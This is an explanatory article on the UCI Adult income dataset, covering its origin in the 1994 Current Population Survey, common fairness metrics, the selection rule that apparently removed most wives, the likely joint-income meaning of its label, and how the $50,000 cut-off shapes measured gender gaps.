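# Sex, race and marital status in the UCI Adult income dataset

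## What the Adult dataset is and how bias in it is measured

The UCI Adult dataset, or Adult, is a table of 48,842 people who answered a United States government survey in 1994. Each row describes one person, and the last column records whether their income exceeds $50,000 a year. Researchers use the table to train and test classifiers, programs that learn from examples like these to predict the same thing about other people. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker, of the computer company Silicon Graphics, donated it in April 1996 to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of datasets at the University of California, Irvine. Adult became the standard test case for research on whether classifiers treat groups of people fairly because it includes sex, race and marital status alongside income, and because high incomes are much more common among its men than among its women.

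### What a record holds

Fourteen columns describe each person, and a fifteenth, called the label, holds the value to predict. UCI's dataset page, *Adult* (1996), lists the columns and their possible values. The right-hand side of the table below shows one real row, the fifth in the copy on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing data and models.

| Column | What it holds | Fifth row |
|---|---|---|
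| age | Years, from 17 to 90 | 28 |
| workclass | Type of employer, or self-employment | Private |
| fnlwgt | A survey weight | 338,409 |
| education | Highest schooling, in 16 levels | Bachelors |
| education-num | The same levels as numbers | 13 |
| marital-status | Seven values, such as never married or divorced | Married-civ-spouse |
| occupation | Fourteen broad groups | Prof-specialty |
| relationship | Husband, wife, own child, other relative, unmarried, not in family | Wife |
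| race | Five categories | Black |
| sex | Female or male | Female |
| capital-gain | Dollars | 0 |
| capital-loss | Dollars | 0 |
| hours-per-week | Usual working hours | 40 |
| native-country | Country of origin | Cuba |
| income (the label) | Above $50,000, or not | Not above |

The row describes a 28-year-old Black woman from Cuba who has a bachelor's degree and works 40 hours a week in a professional job for a private employer. She lives with her husband, a civilian, and has no capital gains or losses and an income of $50,000 or less. Her sex appears both in its own column and in the word "Wife", so a classifier could still infer it if the sex column were deleted.

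Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, counted 3,620 Adult records with a missing value, mostly in the employer and occupation columns. Many researchers drop these records and use the remaining 45,222, about a quarter of which are labelled high-income. A model that predicted low income for everyone would therefore be about 75% accurate, so a reported accuracy of 85% is an improvement of about ten percentage points.

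### Where it came from and why fairness researchers took it up

UCI's page gives the source as the "1994 Census database", which could mean several US Census Bureau products. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced it to the March 1994 supplement to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that supplies the official unemployment figures. They looked for a counterpart to each Adult column among the survey's more than 400 variables. With two exceptions, they accepted a counterpart only if every row of Adult then had an exact match in the survey. Thirteen of the fifteen columns passed, and the country column came very close. Their rebuilt file, IPUMS Adult, has 49,531 rows, 689 more than the original, probably because they could not apply the part of Becker's record filter that relied on the survey weight. It also keeps each person's income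 in dollars, which Adult does not.

The survey was carefully done. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* that the Census Bureau drew a sample to represent the US population and used trained, paid interviewers, and that the people interviewed agreed to answer and described themselves.

Kohavi used the Adult data in 1996 to test a hybrid of two standard classifiers for accuracy, not fairness. The earliest fairness paper on Adult that Ding and colleagues could find is *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), in which Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy looked for an accurate model whose predictions would be statistically independent of a chosen two-valued attribute. They needed data with a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race on which the law forbids discrimination, and Adult had several.

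*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) made the dataset popular. Its method replaces each person's columns with a set of probabilities of belonging to a few "prototype" people, chosen so that women and men are spread over them in the same way. A classifier given only these probabilities therefore has little information about a person's sex. On Adult, the probability of belonging to any given prototype differed between women and men by at most 0.0027. The method became a standard point of comparison, and later authors needed the same data to compare their results with it. Ding and colleagues (2021) found more than 300 fairness papers that used Adult.

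Fabris and colleagues, who counted more strictly, found 118 uses of Adult in 558 fairness articles from major conferences and workshops between 2014 and mid-2021. COMPAS, a file of Florida defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending, was used 81 times, and German Credit, a file of bank customers from the 1970s, 35 times. The researchers attributed the appeal of all three to data that come from real human processes, include protected attributes, and show different outcomes for different groups. Habit also contributed, since a dataset used in the founding papers is a safe choice for later authors.

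Fairness researchers still use Adult often, despite much criticism of the data. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) found 13 fairness papers using Adult at two large conferences in 2023, and 10 using Folktables, the replacement that Ding and colleagues released in 2021. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024), which covers methods for training one model on data that stay with many separate owners, found Adult in 33 of 48 works. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) found it in 48 of 95 software-engineering studies, again more than any other dataset. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), which compares fairness methods on artificial data that protect people's privacy, also uses Adult as one of its four datasets.

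### The measures, on an invented example

Nearly all of this work relies on a few measures, and a small table can show how they differ. The table covers 100 men and 100 women whose incomes a classifier has predicted. The numbers are invented, but the skew in the labels is close to the one in Adult.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the high-income label | 30 | 10 |
| Of these, predicted high | 24 | 6 |
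| Carry the low-income label | 70 | 90 |
| Of these, predicted high | 7 | 3 |
| Predicted high in total | 31 | 9 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the high-income label, here 30% for men and 10% for women. It depends only on the data, not on any classifier.

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups in the share predicted to have high income, here 31% minus 9%, or 22 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, write the condition for no gap as Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), where Ŷ is the prediction and A the group. Many papers call this condition statistical parity.

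The disparate impact ratio uses the same two shares, but divides the disadvantaged group's share by the other group's, which gives 9 / 31, or 0.29. Computed on the labels, the ratio is 10 / 30, or 0.33. A legal rule of thumb, the "80% rule", treats a ratio of 0.8 or less as a sign of disparate impact, and both ratios are far below that. Some papers invert the fraction, including Simson and colleagues, who divide the larger share by the smaller and would report 3.4 for this classifier.

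The true positive rate is the share of actual high earners whom the classifier identifies. It is 80% for men (24 of 30) and 60% for women (6 of 10). The difference of 20 percentage points is the equal opportunity gap.

Equalized odds is stricter, requiring equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of people with the low-income label whom the classifier wrongly places above the line. Here it is 10% for men (7 of 70) and 3.3% for women (3 of 90), so the classifier meets neither requirement. Papers combine the two gaps into one number in different ways. Le Quy and colleagues add them, which gives 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 2. The "average odds difference" is usually their mean, about 13 points. Simson and colleagues use "equalized odds difference" for the gap in true positive rates alone, which most authors would call equal opportunity.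 Among the 95 studies that Nepomuceno and Petrillo mapped, 26 used the average odds difference or a related measure, 25 demographic parity, 24 equal opportunity and 13 disparate impact.

Accuracy alone would have given a quite different impression. The classifier is right about 93 of the women and 87 of the men. It is more accurate for women because most of them fall below the income threshold, so a prediction of "no" is usually correct.

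Hardt and colleagues have two objections to requiring a demographic parity gap of zero, and the example shows both. The first is that closing the gap can force errors. Suppose a perfect classifier predicts high income for exactly the 30 men and 10 women who have it. It has no equal opportunity gap, but its parity gap is 20 points. If the classifier instead predicts high income for 20 people of each sex, it must miss at least 10 high-earning men and wrongly predict high income for at least 10 women. Any other equal number between 10 and 30 also produces at least 20 errors. The second objection is that parity does not restrict which people within each group are predicted to have high income. A classifier could pick 20 men who are high earners and 20 women at random, about two of whom would be high earners, and still have a parity gap of zero.

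Equal opportunity avoids both problems, but it treats the labels as the truth, so it can't detect unfairness in the incomes themselves. Requiring a classifier to have equal error rates for both sexes and also to predict high income equally often for both would leave its predictions with no information about income. Suppose it has the same true positive rate t and the same false positive rate f for both sexes. It predicts high income for 0.3t + 0.7f of the men and 0.1t + 0.9f of the women, a difference of 0.2 × (t − f). This is zero only if t equals f, which means the classifier picks high earners no more often than anyone else. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, cite the general form of this result for yes/no predictions and find that the two conditions can hold together in special cases when there are more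 than two possible answers.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Grazioso and colleagues also criticize the literature for using "fairness", "bias" and "discrimination" interchangeably. Zemel and colleagues, for instance, call the demographic parity gap "discrimination" and describe it as a measure of bias. Discrimination is a narrower idea in law. Under European Union rules, a statistical disparity can support a presumption of discrimination, but the practice may still have an objective justification. Statisticians use "bias" to mean systematic error in an estimate, so in work on Adult the word can refer to at least three different things.

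One possibility is that the data correctly record a real inequality. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, call this historical bias and define it as a mismatch between the world as it is and the values a model ought to carry forward. If 30 men and 10 women really earned above the income threshold, a perfect survey would have produced the same figures. Whether to call this bias depends on a moral premise. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), historical bias exists only where an outcome depends on a protected characteristic and in principle should not. Somebody who accepts the recorded differences as legitimate grounds for unequal treatment would see no historical bias.

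Bias can also be an error in who or what the survey recorded. Suresh and Guttag distinguish representation bias, which comes from the choice of people, from measurement bias, which comes from columns that are poor proxies for the thing of interest. COMPAS is the well-known case of measurement bias, since its label records rearrest rather than reoffending. In Adult, the likely sources of error are Becker's filter and the definition of income. Such errors also distort the measures of bias. If five of the 90 women labelled low-income in fact earned more than $50,000, and the classifier also placed them below that line, the true positive rate for women would be 6 of 15, or 40%, but the paper would still report 60%.

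The remaining sense of bias is an error that the model makes. The lower true positive rate for women in the example is this kind of bias, because 10 women are labelled as high earners and the classifier finds six. Of the studies that Nepomuceno and Petrillo mapped, 64 deal with model bias and 34 with bias in the data.

The measures reflect these three things in different proportions. Of the 22 points of parity gap in the example, 20 are already in the labels and the classifier's mistakes add two. The equal opportunity gap reflects only the model's errors, provided that the labels are right. None of these measures can show whether the 20 points in the labels come from a real inequality or from a faulty record. Hardt and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Any test that uses only predictions, labels and group membership will give the same result for situations with different causes,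 some of which we might think fair and others not. Telling these causes apart requires knowing how the survey chose its people and what its income question covered.

Fairness corrections aim to shrink the gaps before, during or after training. A correction before training changes the data, and Zemel and colleagues do this with prototypes. A correction during training changes the learning procedure, for example by limiting the gap that the finished classifier may show. A correction after training changes the classifier's predictions but not the classifier itself, and Hardt and colleagues do this by giving each group its own cut-off on the classifier's score.

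## Whose records and whose income the data contain

Adult contains 32,650 men and 16,192 women, about two men for every woman, although the survey it came from covered slightly more women than men. Its relationship column lists 19,716 husbands and only 2,331 wives. The survey included the other wives, but Barry Becker's selection of records for the file left them out, and the probable reason also affects what the income label measures.

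### The four conditions for inclusion

The donors' notes, which UCI distributes with the data, give the selection rule in one line:

((AAGE>16) && (AGI>100) && (AFNLWGT>1) && (HRSWK>0))

The four names are Census Bureau variables for age, adjusted gross income, survey weight and usual weekly hours of work. A person had to meet all four conditions. The notes call the result a set of "reasonably clean records", so Becker was probably trying to remove unusable rows rather than select a particular population.

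The age condition removes everyone aged 16 or under. Most of them were children without income data, because the survey asked only people aged 15 and over about their income. In practice the condition matters only for 15- and 16-year-olds with jobs.

The hours condition removes anyone who did not work in the year before the interview, such as retired people, full-time homemakers and students without jobs. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey, March 1996*, the handbook for the same survey two years later, explains that work and income data describe the preceding year, while demographic data describe the time of the survey. Adult's incomes are therefore from 1993 and its marital statuses from March 1994. For example, someone who was single throughout 1993 and married in January 1994 appears as married, with their income from 1993.

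The weight condition removes records that had no weight in the ordinary monthly survey. According to the same handbook, the March sample adds men in the armed forces who live with their families and about 2,500 interviewed Hispanic households, and the monthly employment figures include neither group. These records are the most likely to have had a weight of zero, though the handbook does not state this. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the file without the condition and gained only 689 rows. Since 2,500 Hispanic households would probably contain more than 689 workers, the extra rows may be mostly servicemen.

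The income condition removes anyone whose adjusted gross income (AGI) was $100 or less. IPUMS CPS, a University of Minnesota service that republishes the survey in a consistent format, defines AGI as a person's pre-tax income from taxable sources, minus items such as retirement contributions and alimony paid. The condition can exclude people living on untaxed benefits and business owners who made a loss. Such cases should be rare among people who had worked during the year, yet this is the only one of the four conditions that could have removed most of the working wives.

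### Where the wives went

*Census-Income*, a larger file hosted on OpenML, provides an estimate of the size of the loss. It covers 299,285 people, including children, from the 1994 and 1995 surveys. About 52% of them are female, and 127,319 are married and living with their spouse. Half of these must be wives, so each year's survey has roughly 31,800 wives and as many husbands. Adult's 19,716 husbands are about 62% of that number, and its 2,331 wives are about 7%.

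Of the four conditions, only the income condition could explain the difference. Almost no wives were under 17. In the rebuilt file, the weight condition accounts for at most a few hundred rows. The hours condition removes more wives than husbands, but about 60% of American wives were in the labour force in the mid-1990s, which would have left around 19,000 of them in the file.

A working wife could fail it because a married couple in the United States may file one joint tax return, which has a single AGI for both partners. The survey does not ask people about their returns. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Tax Model for the CPS ASEC* explains that a computer model estimates taxes from the survey answers and the tax rules. In the file on OpenML, 119,325 people have a joint filing status, about 94% of the number who were married and living with a spouse. For nearly every couple, then, the model produced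 one income figure for two people, and the Census Bureau had to decide whose record would hold it.

IPUMS CPS's *UH_AGI_A1*, the entry for the AGI variable of 1992 to 2010, describes it as covering "All persons however value is from tax filing unit head". This could mean that the Census Bureau copied the head's figure to everyone on the return, or that it entered the figure only on the head's record. If it had copied the figure, working wives would have passed the income condition along with their husbands, and Adult would contain many thousands more of them. Their absence suggests that the figure appeared once, usually on the husband's record. A wife on a joint return would then have had an AGI of zero however much she earned, and Becker's rule would have dropped her.

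This explanation is an inference that fits the counts well, but the IPUMS entry does not state what the second spouse's record contained. The U.S. Census Bureau labels AGI "Estimated adjusted gross income - Person" in its variable list for the following year's survey, but "Person" shows only that the figure belongs to a person's record rather than a family or household record. The 2,331 wives who remain may be women whom the tax model treated as the head of the return, perhaps because their households listed them first.

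If the inference is right, the rule treats couples in some odd ways. The table shows four invented households, with the husband as the head of any joint return and no deductions.

| Household | AGI on each record | What Adult contains |
|---|---|---|
| Husband earns $30,000, wife earns $25,000 | His $55,000, hers $0 | Husband, labelled high-income |
| Husband earns $55,000, wife has no paid work | His $55,000, hers $0 | Husband, labelled high-income |
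| Husband has no paid work, wife earns $55,000 | His $55,000, hers $0 | Nobody |
| Unmarried woman earns $30,000 | Hers $30,000 | The woman, labelled low-income |

The first two couples are indistinguishable by income in Adult, although one husband earns nearly twice as much as the other. Neither member of the third couple appears in the data, because the husband fails the hours condition and the wife fails the income condition. The unmarried woman earns the same as the first husband but gets the opposite label.

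### Personal or joint income

Most papers on Adult describe the label as a person's own income. Salimi, Gehrke and Suciu (2018) were among the first to dispute this, in *Bias in OLAP Queries*. They compared the incomes of men and women in Adult using their tool HypDB, which checks whether a simple comparison of group averages is misleading because the groups differ in other ways. HypDB's analysis attributed most of the gap to marital status and also showed that the file contained more married men than married women. The researchers explained this by the label, which they identified as adjusted gross income (AGI). They wrote that AGI depends on whether a couple files jointly, so it could be a household's income. They concluded that Adult "is inconsistent and should not be used to investigate gender discrimination".

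Ding and colleagues treat the label as a measure of personal income, describing the task as predicting whether an individual earns more than $50,000 and locating that threshold within the distribution of individual income. Their datasheet for IPUMS Adult, the rebuilt file, also states that each row represents an individual. Neither the paper nor the datasheet names the survey variable that supplied the income column.

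The method of reconstruction gives a good indication, however. Ding and colleagues chose the survey because the documentation of Kohavi's larger file named it. For each Adult column, they searched the IPUMS catalogue by keyword and translated the survey's codes into Adult's by hand. They required each new candidate, together with all the columns they had already matched, to match exactly for every row.

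Income must be one of the 13 columns that passed, because the two exceptions were the country and the survey weight. The matched variable is therefore very unlikely to have been the main alternative, total personal income. The IPUMS CPS entry for that variable, *INCTOT*, defines it as each respondent's own pre-tax income from all sources, as reported to the interviewer. Adult would label the first husband in the table high-income because the couple's AGI is $55,000, but his personal income is $30,000. If the researchers had matched on personal income, they would have needed to find another man in the survey with the same age, occupation, hours and so on, but with a personal income above $50,000. Across thousands of such couples, some of these searches would have failed.

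The rebuilt file's row count supports the same conclusion. The file has 689 more rows than the original Adult dataset, but selecting people by personal income above $100 would have kept most working wives and added many thousands of rows.

The notes at UCI list the steps that turned the survey data into Adult, beginning with "Discretized agrossincome into two ranges with threshold 50,000". The notes to the larger file on OpenML state that its label comes from total personal income "rather than the 'adjusted gross income'" and warn that it may therefore behave differently from Adult's. Kohavi was a donor of both files.

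The label is therefore almost certainly based on AGI. Whether it is a couple's AGI depends on the inference about joint returns, which can also be checked against the incomes of Adult's wives. In the 32,561 training rows, 745 of 1,568 wives (48%) have the high-income label, as do 5,918 of 13,193 husbands (45%). In the larger file, which uses personal income, only 5.5% of people listed as the householder's spouse are above $50,000, compared with 12.8% of householders. That file includes people without jobs, which lowers both figures, but joblessness alone would reduce 48% to 5.5% only if nearly nine in ten spouses were out of work. This check is weaker evidence than the donors' notes, because the few wives left in Adult are an unusual group and may include many who were their family's main earner.

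The evidence as a whole favours Salimi and colleagues. For married people the label most likely reflects the couple's combined income, and for everyone else their own. This is consistent with the exact matches that Ding and colleagues found, since a couple's income stored on one partner's record is still a variable in that record. Husbands make up 60% of the men in Adult and wives 14% of the women, so the label includes a partner's earnings far more often for men than for women. IPUMS Adult probably has the same problem, even though it keeps income in dollars. Its figure for a married man would usually be the couple's total, and nothing in the file shows how much of it he earned.

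Salimi and colleagues mistakenly described the label as the AGI on a person's tax forms. The survey didn't collect tax forms. According to IPUMS CPS, the Census Bureau's model simulates tax returns from the survey answers and outside sources such as Internal Revenue Service statistics. Ding and colleagues' datasheet is also inaccurate for this column, because it describes the data as reported by the people surveyed.

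The same applies to capital gains and losses, two of the columns that classifiers use to predict the label. The U.S. Census Bureau calls both "estimated". Amy O'Hara of the Census Bureau reports that the model in use from 1979 to 2002 assigned average amounts of capital gains to people at random. Capital gains are also part of AGI, so when a classifier learns to associate large capital gains with high income, it is partly learning how the Census Bureau's model combined the two figures.

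### What the survey weight is for

The fnlwgt column, short for "final weight", describes how many people a record stands for. Surveys need such weights because people do not all have the same chance of selection, and because some households refuse to take part or are never at home. According to the notes at UCI, this survey is 51 separate samples, one for each state and the District of Columbia, each with its own probability of selection.

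According to the U.S. Census Bureau, the calculation starts from a person's chance of selection and then adjusts for households that gave no interview. Further adjustments bring the weighted sample into line with the known population. The donors' notes list three sets of population totals that the weights must reproduce:

- the number of people aged 16 and over in each state
- the number of people by Hispanic origin, age and sex
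- the number of people by race, age and sex

Adjusting the weights to fit one set of population totals disturbs the fit to the other two, so the Census Bureau goes through all three sets six times. The totals cover only civilians outside institutions such as prisons and nursing homes.

Adult's weights are probably in hundredths of a person. The 28-year-old woman from Cuba in the fifth row has a weight of 338,409, so she would represent about 3,384 people. If the weights were in whole people, the file's 48,842 rows would represent billions at such values. Weights in the larger file on OpenML are similar to 3,384 in scale, with an average of 1,740 and a maximum of 18,656.

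Ignoring the weights can change a result considerably. Suppose a survey interviews 100 people in a small state, each representing 500, and 100 in a large state, each representing 3,000. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second have high incomes, the unweighted share is 20%, but the weighted share is 95,000 out of 350,000, or 27%. According to the notes to the larger file, any real analysis must use the weights. Ding and colleagues make the same point about IPUMS Adult in their datasheet. The familiar figures of 30% for men and 11% for women are unweighted, so they describe the rows in the file and can't be used as estimates for American men and women, or even for American workers.

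This is difficult to correct. The donors warn that the weights of similar people are comparable only within a state, but Adult has no column for state. Adult also carries the weight meant for the monthly employment survey. For income and other data from the March supplement, the U.S. Census Bureau prescribes a different weight, which covers the additional households and gives a husband and wife the same value. Ding and colleagues could not find an exact match for Adult's weights among those IPUMS publishes, and left the column out of their experiments.

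UCI lists the survey weight, fnlwgt, among the features a classifier is supposed to learn from. Using it that way is a mistake, because the weight reflects how the survey chose and adjusted its sample. The notes to the larger file on OpenML advise against giving that file's weight column to classifiers.

The weights cannot correct for the selection rule, because the Census Bureau calculated them for the whole survey, before Becker removed anyone. At the larger file's average of 1,740 people per record, the survey's wives would represent about 55 million women, while the 2,331 wives in Adult would represent about 4 million.

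## The income gap between women and men, and the $50,000 line

In Adult, 10.8% of the women and 30.0% of the men have the high-income label. *FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) gives the counts behind these shares, which cover half of the file: 876 of 8,094 women and 4,905 of 16,327 men. The difference is 19.2 percentage points and the disparate impact ratio is 0.36, so a woman in the file is about a third as likely as a man to have the label.

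The 80% rule, also called the four-fifths guideline, comes from US rules on employee selection issued in 1978. For Adult to meet it, 24% of the women would need the high-income label, or 1,945 women in that half of the file instead of 876. The rule is not a strict limit. Tramèr and colleagues explain that a smaller disparity can still count as discriminatory if it is statistically significant, and that a larger one may not count if it could be due to chance. An employer can also defend a disparity as a business necessity. In Adult, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance between groups of this size is effectively zero.

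The guideline applies to decisions such as hiring, but the labels in Adult record whether people earned more than $50,000. The ratio of 0.36 measures the size of the gap and does not establish discrimination. The ratio would matter legally if an employer used a classifier trained on Adult to choose whom to interview, because a classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would select women at 36% of the rate for men.

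### Education, hours and occupation

FairTest is a program that searches a dataset for subgroups in which an outcome is unusually strongly linked to a protected attribute. It divides the data in half. In one half it repeatedly splits people by columns such as age, education or working hours, each time choosing the split that makes the link between sex and income strongest on average. It then measures the link again in the other half, where chance patterns should disappear. In Adult it found 108 candidate groups, of which 57 passed the statistical test. It reported 10 and left out any group whose link was no stronger than that of a larger group containing it.

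The top two groups on the list for sex were older people with a mid-level education and people with a higher education. The table shows both, with gaps and ratios calculated from the published counts. The last row covers everyone else in that half of the file.

| Group | Women with high income | Men with high income | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.8% of 8,094 | 30.0% of 16,327 | 19.2 | 0.36 |
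| Education 9 to 11, aged 47 or over | 11.9% of 480 | 44.2% of 891 | 32.3 | 0.27 |
| Education 12 or above | 23.6% of 2,086 | 54.2% of 4,705 | 30.6 | 0.44 |
| Everyone else | 5.9% of 5,528 | 18.3% of 10,731 | 12.4 | 0.32 |

Tramèr and colleagues describe the education figures as years of schooling, but the figures are Adult's codes for 16 levels of education. Code 9 is a high-school diploma, 11 a vocational two-year degree, 12 an academic two-year degree and 13 a bachelor's degree. The people in the second row therefore finished high school, and some went to college. The third row excludes people who stopped at high school, although twelve years of schooling would normally include them.

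The researchers were surprised by the result for educated women and knew of no earlier fairness paper that had reported it. Whether these women are worse off depends on the measure. Their gap of 30.6 points is much wider than the gap for the whole file, but their ratio of 0.44 is closer to equality than the overall 0.36. High incomes are common among educated men, so the gap in points can be large even though educated women do better relative to men than other women do. For the older group with a middling education, both measures are worse than average. FairTest ranks groups by normalized mutual information, which is 0 when a person's sex gives no information about their label and 1 when one fully determines the other. The range of plausible values was 0.038 to 0.054 for the whole file, 0.053 to 0.144 for the older group and 0.052 to 0.088 for the educated one. Both groups' ranges overlap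 slightly with the range for the whole file, so the evidence that the link is stronger in these groups is reasonable but not overwhelming.

The difference in schooling between women and men explains very little of the overall gap. About 26% of the women and 29% of the men are at level 12 or above. If the women's share rose to 29% and their chances of a high income at each level stayed the same, the proportion of women with the high-income label would rise only from 10.8% to 11.3%. A finer division of schooling might explain somewhat more. Le Quy and colleagues count at least five times as many men as women among highly educated people with high incomes. This is a wider gap than the rates in the table show, partly because Adult has more than twice as many highly educated men as women.

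Working hours differ more. Le Quy and colleagues report that about seven times as many men as women work more than 40 hours a week. Their analysis groups hours into under 40, 40 to 60 and over 60, so it is unclear which hours this figure covers. Since the file has two men for every woman, a man would be about three and a half times as likely as a woman to work such hours. Longer hours usually bring more pay, so they must account for some of the gap. FairTest could split on hours, and did so in its analysis of race, but hours did not define either of its two leading groups for sex.

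The gap also remains among people who worked all 52 weeks of the year. In the larger census file on OpenML, which uses personal income, Le Quy and colleagues found about five times as many men as women above $50,000 in this group.

The evidence on occupation is weaker. For the larger file, Le Quy and colleagues built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which a line between two columns means that one gives information about the other. Lines connect income directly to sex, occupation and weeks worked. Taken literally, this means that sex helps to predict income even among people with the same occupation and weeks worked. However, the researchers reduced the 47 occupation codes to two groups, codes up to 10 and codes above 10, and built the network on a tenth of the data. People in the same group could have very different jobs, and those differences may explain some of the apparent effect of sex.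 Adult's 14 occupations are also broad. "Prof-specialty", for example, covers both nurses and surgeons, so women and men in that category don't necessarily do the same work.

### How much of the gap is national

American women also earned less than men in official statistics. Among people who worked full-time all year, the median woman earned about 72% as much as the median man in both 1993, the year to which Adult's incomes refer, and 1994. These figures come from the Census Bureau series that the Institute for Women's Policy Research uses in its *National Wage Gap Fact Sheet* (2026).

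The gap has since narrowed, though not steadily. The Census Bureau's *Income in the United States* put the ratio at 82.7% for 2023 and 80.9% for 2024. In 2025, women's earnings rose by 3.2% while men's fell slightly, which brought the ratio to nearly 84%, according to ABC News' *US household income top pre-pandemic levels for the 1st time* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics compares the weekly pay of full-time workers. Its 2025 medians were $1,089 for women and $1,326 for men, a ratio of 82.1%. For the third quarter of 2026, they were $1,135 and $1,359, or about 84%, according to USAFacts' *What is the gender pay gap in the US?* The ratio is lower when part-time and part-year workers are included. IWPR puts it at 75.6% for all workers with earnings in 2024.

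The ratio of 0.36 in Adult is much lower than the national ratio of 0.72, but the two measure different things. The national figure is women's median earnings divided by men's. Adult's figure is the share of women with incomes above $50,000 divided by the share of men with incomes above it. Most people of either sex don't exceed $50,000, and a moderate difference in typical pay becomes a large difference in the shares above a line that high.

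A hypothetical population shows how a pay gap affects the shares of women and men who earn more than $50,000. Suppose the median man earns $35,000 and every woman earns 72% as much as the man at the same rank, so the median woman earns $25,200. Suppose also that incomes follow a lognormal curve, a shape often used for earnings, with many people at modest incomes and a long tail of high ones. With a standard deviation of 0.7 on the logarithmic scale, 30.5% of men earn more than $50,000, close to the 30% in Adult, compared with 16.4% of women. The 28% pay gap therefore produces a 14-point gap between these shares and a disparate impact ratio of 0.54.

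On these assumptions, the national difference in full-time pay would account for about three-quarters of Adult's 19-point gap. Part-time and part-year work would account for some of the rest, because Adult includes everyone who worked at all. Including these workers lowered the national ratio of women's to men's pay by about five points in 2024. A similar reduction in 1993, from 72% to 67%, would leave 140 women in 1,000 above the line, and a larger reduction would bring the number closer to Adult's 108. The calculation is rough, since a different spread of incomes would change the results, but it suggests that most of the gap could come from ordinary pay inequality.

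The calculation also takes the men's 30% as given, although wives' earnings probably inflate that figure, and most working wives are missing from the women's figure. The larger file avoids both problems. By Le Quy and colleagues' count, about 10.0% of the men in it and 2.5% of the women have personal incomes above $50,000, a ratio of 0.25. The file includes children and people without jobs, so its ratio can't be compared directly with Adult's. But it does show that a large gap between the sexes would exist in this survey even without Adult's selection rule or income definition.

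If women in the invented population earned 84% as much as men, the present US ratio, 224 in 1,000 women would be above the line, compared with the same 305 in 1,000 men. The gap would be 8 points instead of 14, and the ratio of women's share to men's would be 0.73, still below four-fifths. Adult's 19-point gap is therefore a poor guide to the gap in the United States today, even if it fairly represented American workers in 1993.

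### Why the line matters

The donors of Adult chose the $50,000 line, which the survey did not require, when they turned the income column into a yes/no label. A different line would have produced a different gap from the same incomes. The table applies four cut-offs to the invented population, in which women always earn 72% as much as men of the same rank.

| Cut-off | Men above it, per 1,000 | Women above it, per 1,000 | Gap in points | Ratio |
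|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 963 | 907 | 5.6 | 0.94 |
| $25,000 | 685 | 505 | 18.0 | 0.74 |
| $50,000 | 305 | 164 | 14.1 | 0.54 |
| $70,000 | 161 | 72 | 8.9 | 0.45 |

The gap depends on how many pairs of men and women of equal rank the line separates. A man earning $55,000 and the woman of the same rank, who earns $39,600, are separated by a $50,000 line but not by a $25,000 line. A cut-off of $10,000 separates few pairs because nearly everyone of either sex earns more, and a cut-off of $70,000 separates relatively few because most people earn less. The gap is widest in the middle of the scale, where incomes are most crowded.

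Unlike the gap in points, the ratio falls steadily as the line rises. With the same incomes throughout, the invented population comfortably meets the four-fifths guideline at $10,000, but at $70,000 the women's share is less than half the men's. Someone who wanted this population to look fairly equal could choose a low line and report either measure, or choose a high line and report only the gap in points.

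Ding and colleagues put the median income in 1994 at $26,000, so the $50,000 line was nearly twice the median. It fell at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. The researchers call the line "idiosyncratic" and describe it as rather extreme.

They present these as percentiles of individual income in the United States, but the figures match the shares in Adult almost exactly. In Tramèr and colleagues' half of the file, 76% of all people, 88% of Black people and 89% of women are at or below $50,000. In the larger file, which covers everyone in the survey, about 94% of people are. The percentiles therefore probably describe the people in Adult, not the country, and show how unusual it is for a woman or a Black person in the data to be labeled as earning more than $50,000.

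### Moving the line for a real model

Ding and colleagues also tested how much the choice of cut-off affects a classifier. Using the dollar incomes in IPUMS Adult, they moved the cut-off from $6,000 to about $70,000 and trained a new model at each step to predict whether a person's income was above it. The other columns stayed the same.

Each model was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts people by a series of yes/no questions about their data, and boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to reduce the remaining errors. The researchers used five trees with up to five questions in a row. These settings did slightly better than the software's defaults at $50,000, and the researchers kept them for the other cut-offs, where they may not have been the best choice. The researchers trained the models on 32,094 people and tested them on 13,755. The total is about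 3,700 fewer than the rebuilt file contains, probably because the researchers dropped records with missing values.

The uncorrected model's accuracy, demographic parity gap and equal opportunity gap all varied substantially with the income cut-off. The paper plots these results as curves without listing the values, but the share of people above each cut-off explains much of the variation in accuracy. Always predicting the more common answer is right 76% of the time at $50,000 but only 50% of the time at the median of $26,000, so a model with the lower cut-off must get more of its accuracy from what it learns about people.

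The demographic parity gap of a perfect classifier equals the gap in the labels, so an accurate model should have its largest parity gap near the middle of the income scale, as in the invented population. The equal opportunity gap has no such simple link to the cut-off, because it depends on how well the columns identify the high earners in each group. The gaps in this experiment are probably between white and Black people, whom Ding and colleagues compare in much of their paper, but the arithmetic of the parity gap is the same for any two groups whose incomes differ.

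Ding and colleagues conclude that the $50,000 line often understates the wider inequality. The parity gap in the invented population fits this conclusion, since it is 18 points at $25,000 and 14 at $50,000. The disparate impact ratio points the other way, because it is further from equality at $50,000 (0.54) than at $25,000 (0.74). The choice of measure and cut-off could therefore make the same inequality look better or worse. Fairness corrections also reduce accuracy more near $25,000 than near $50,000.

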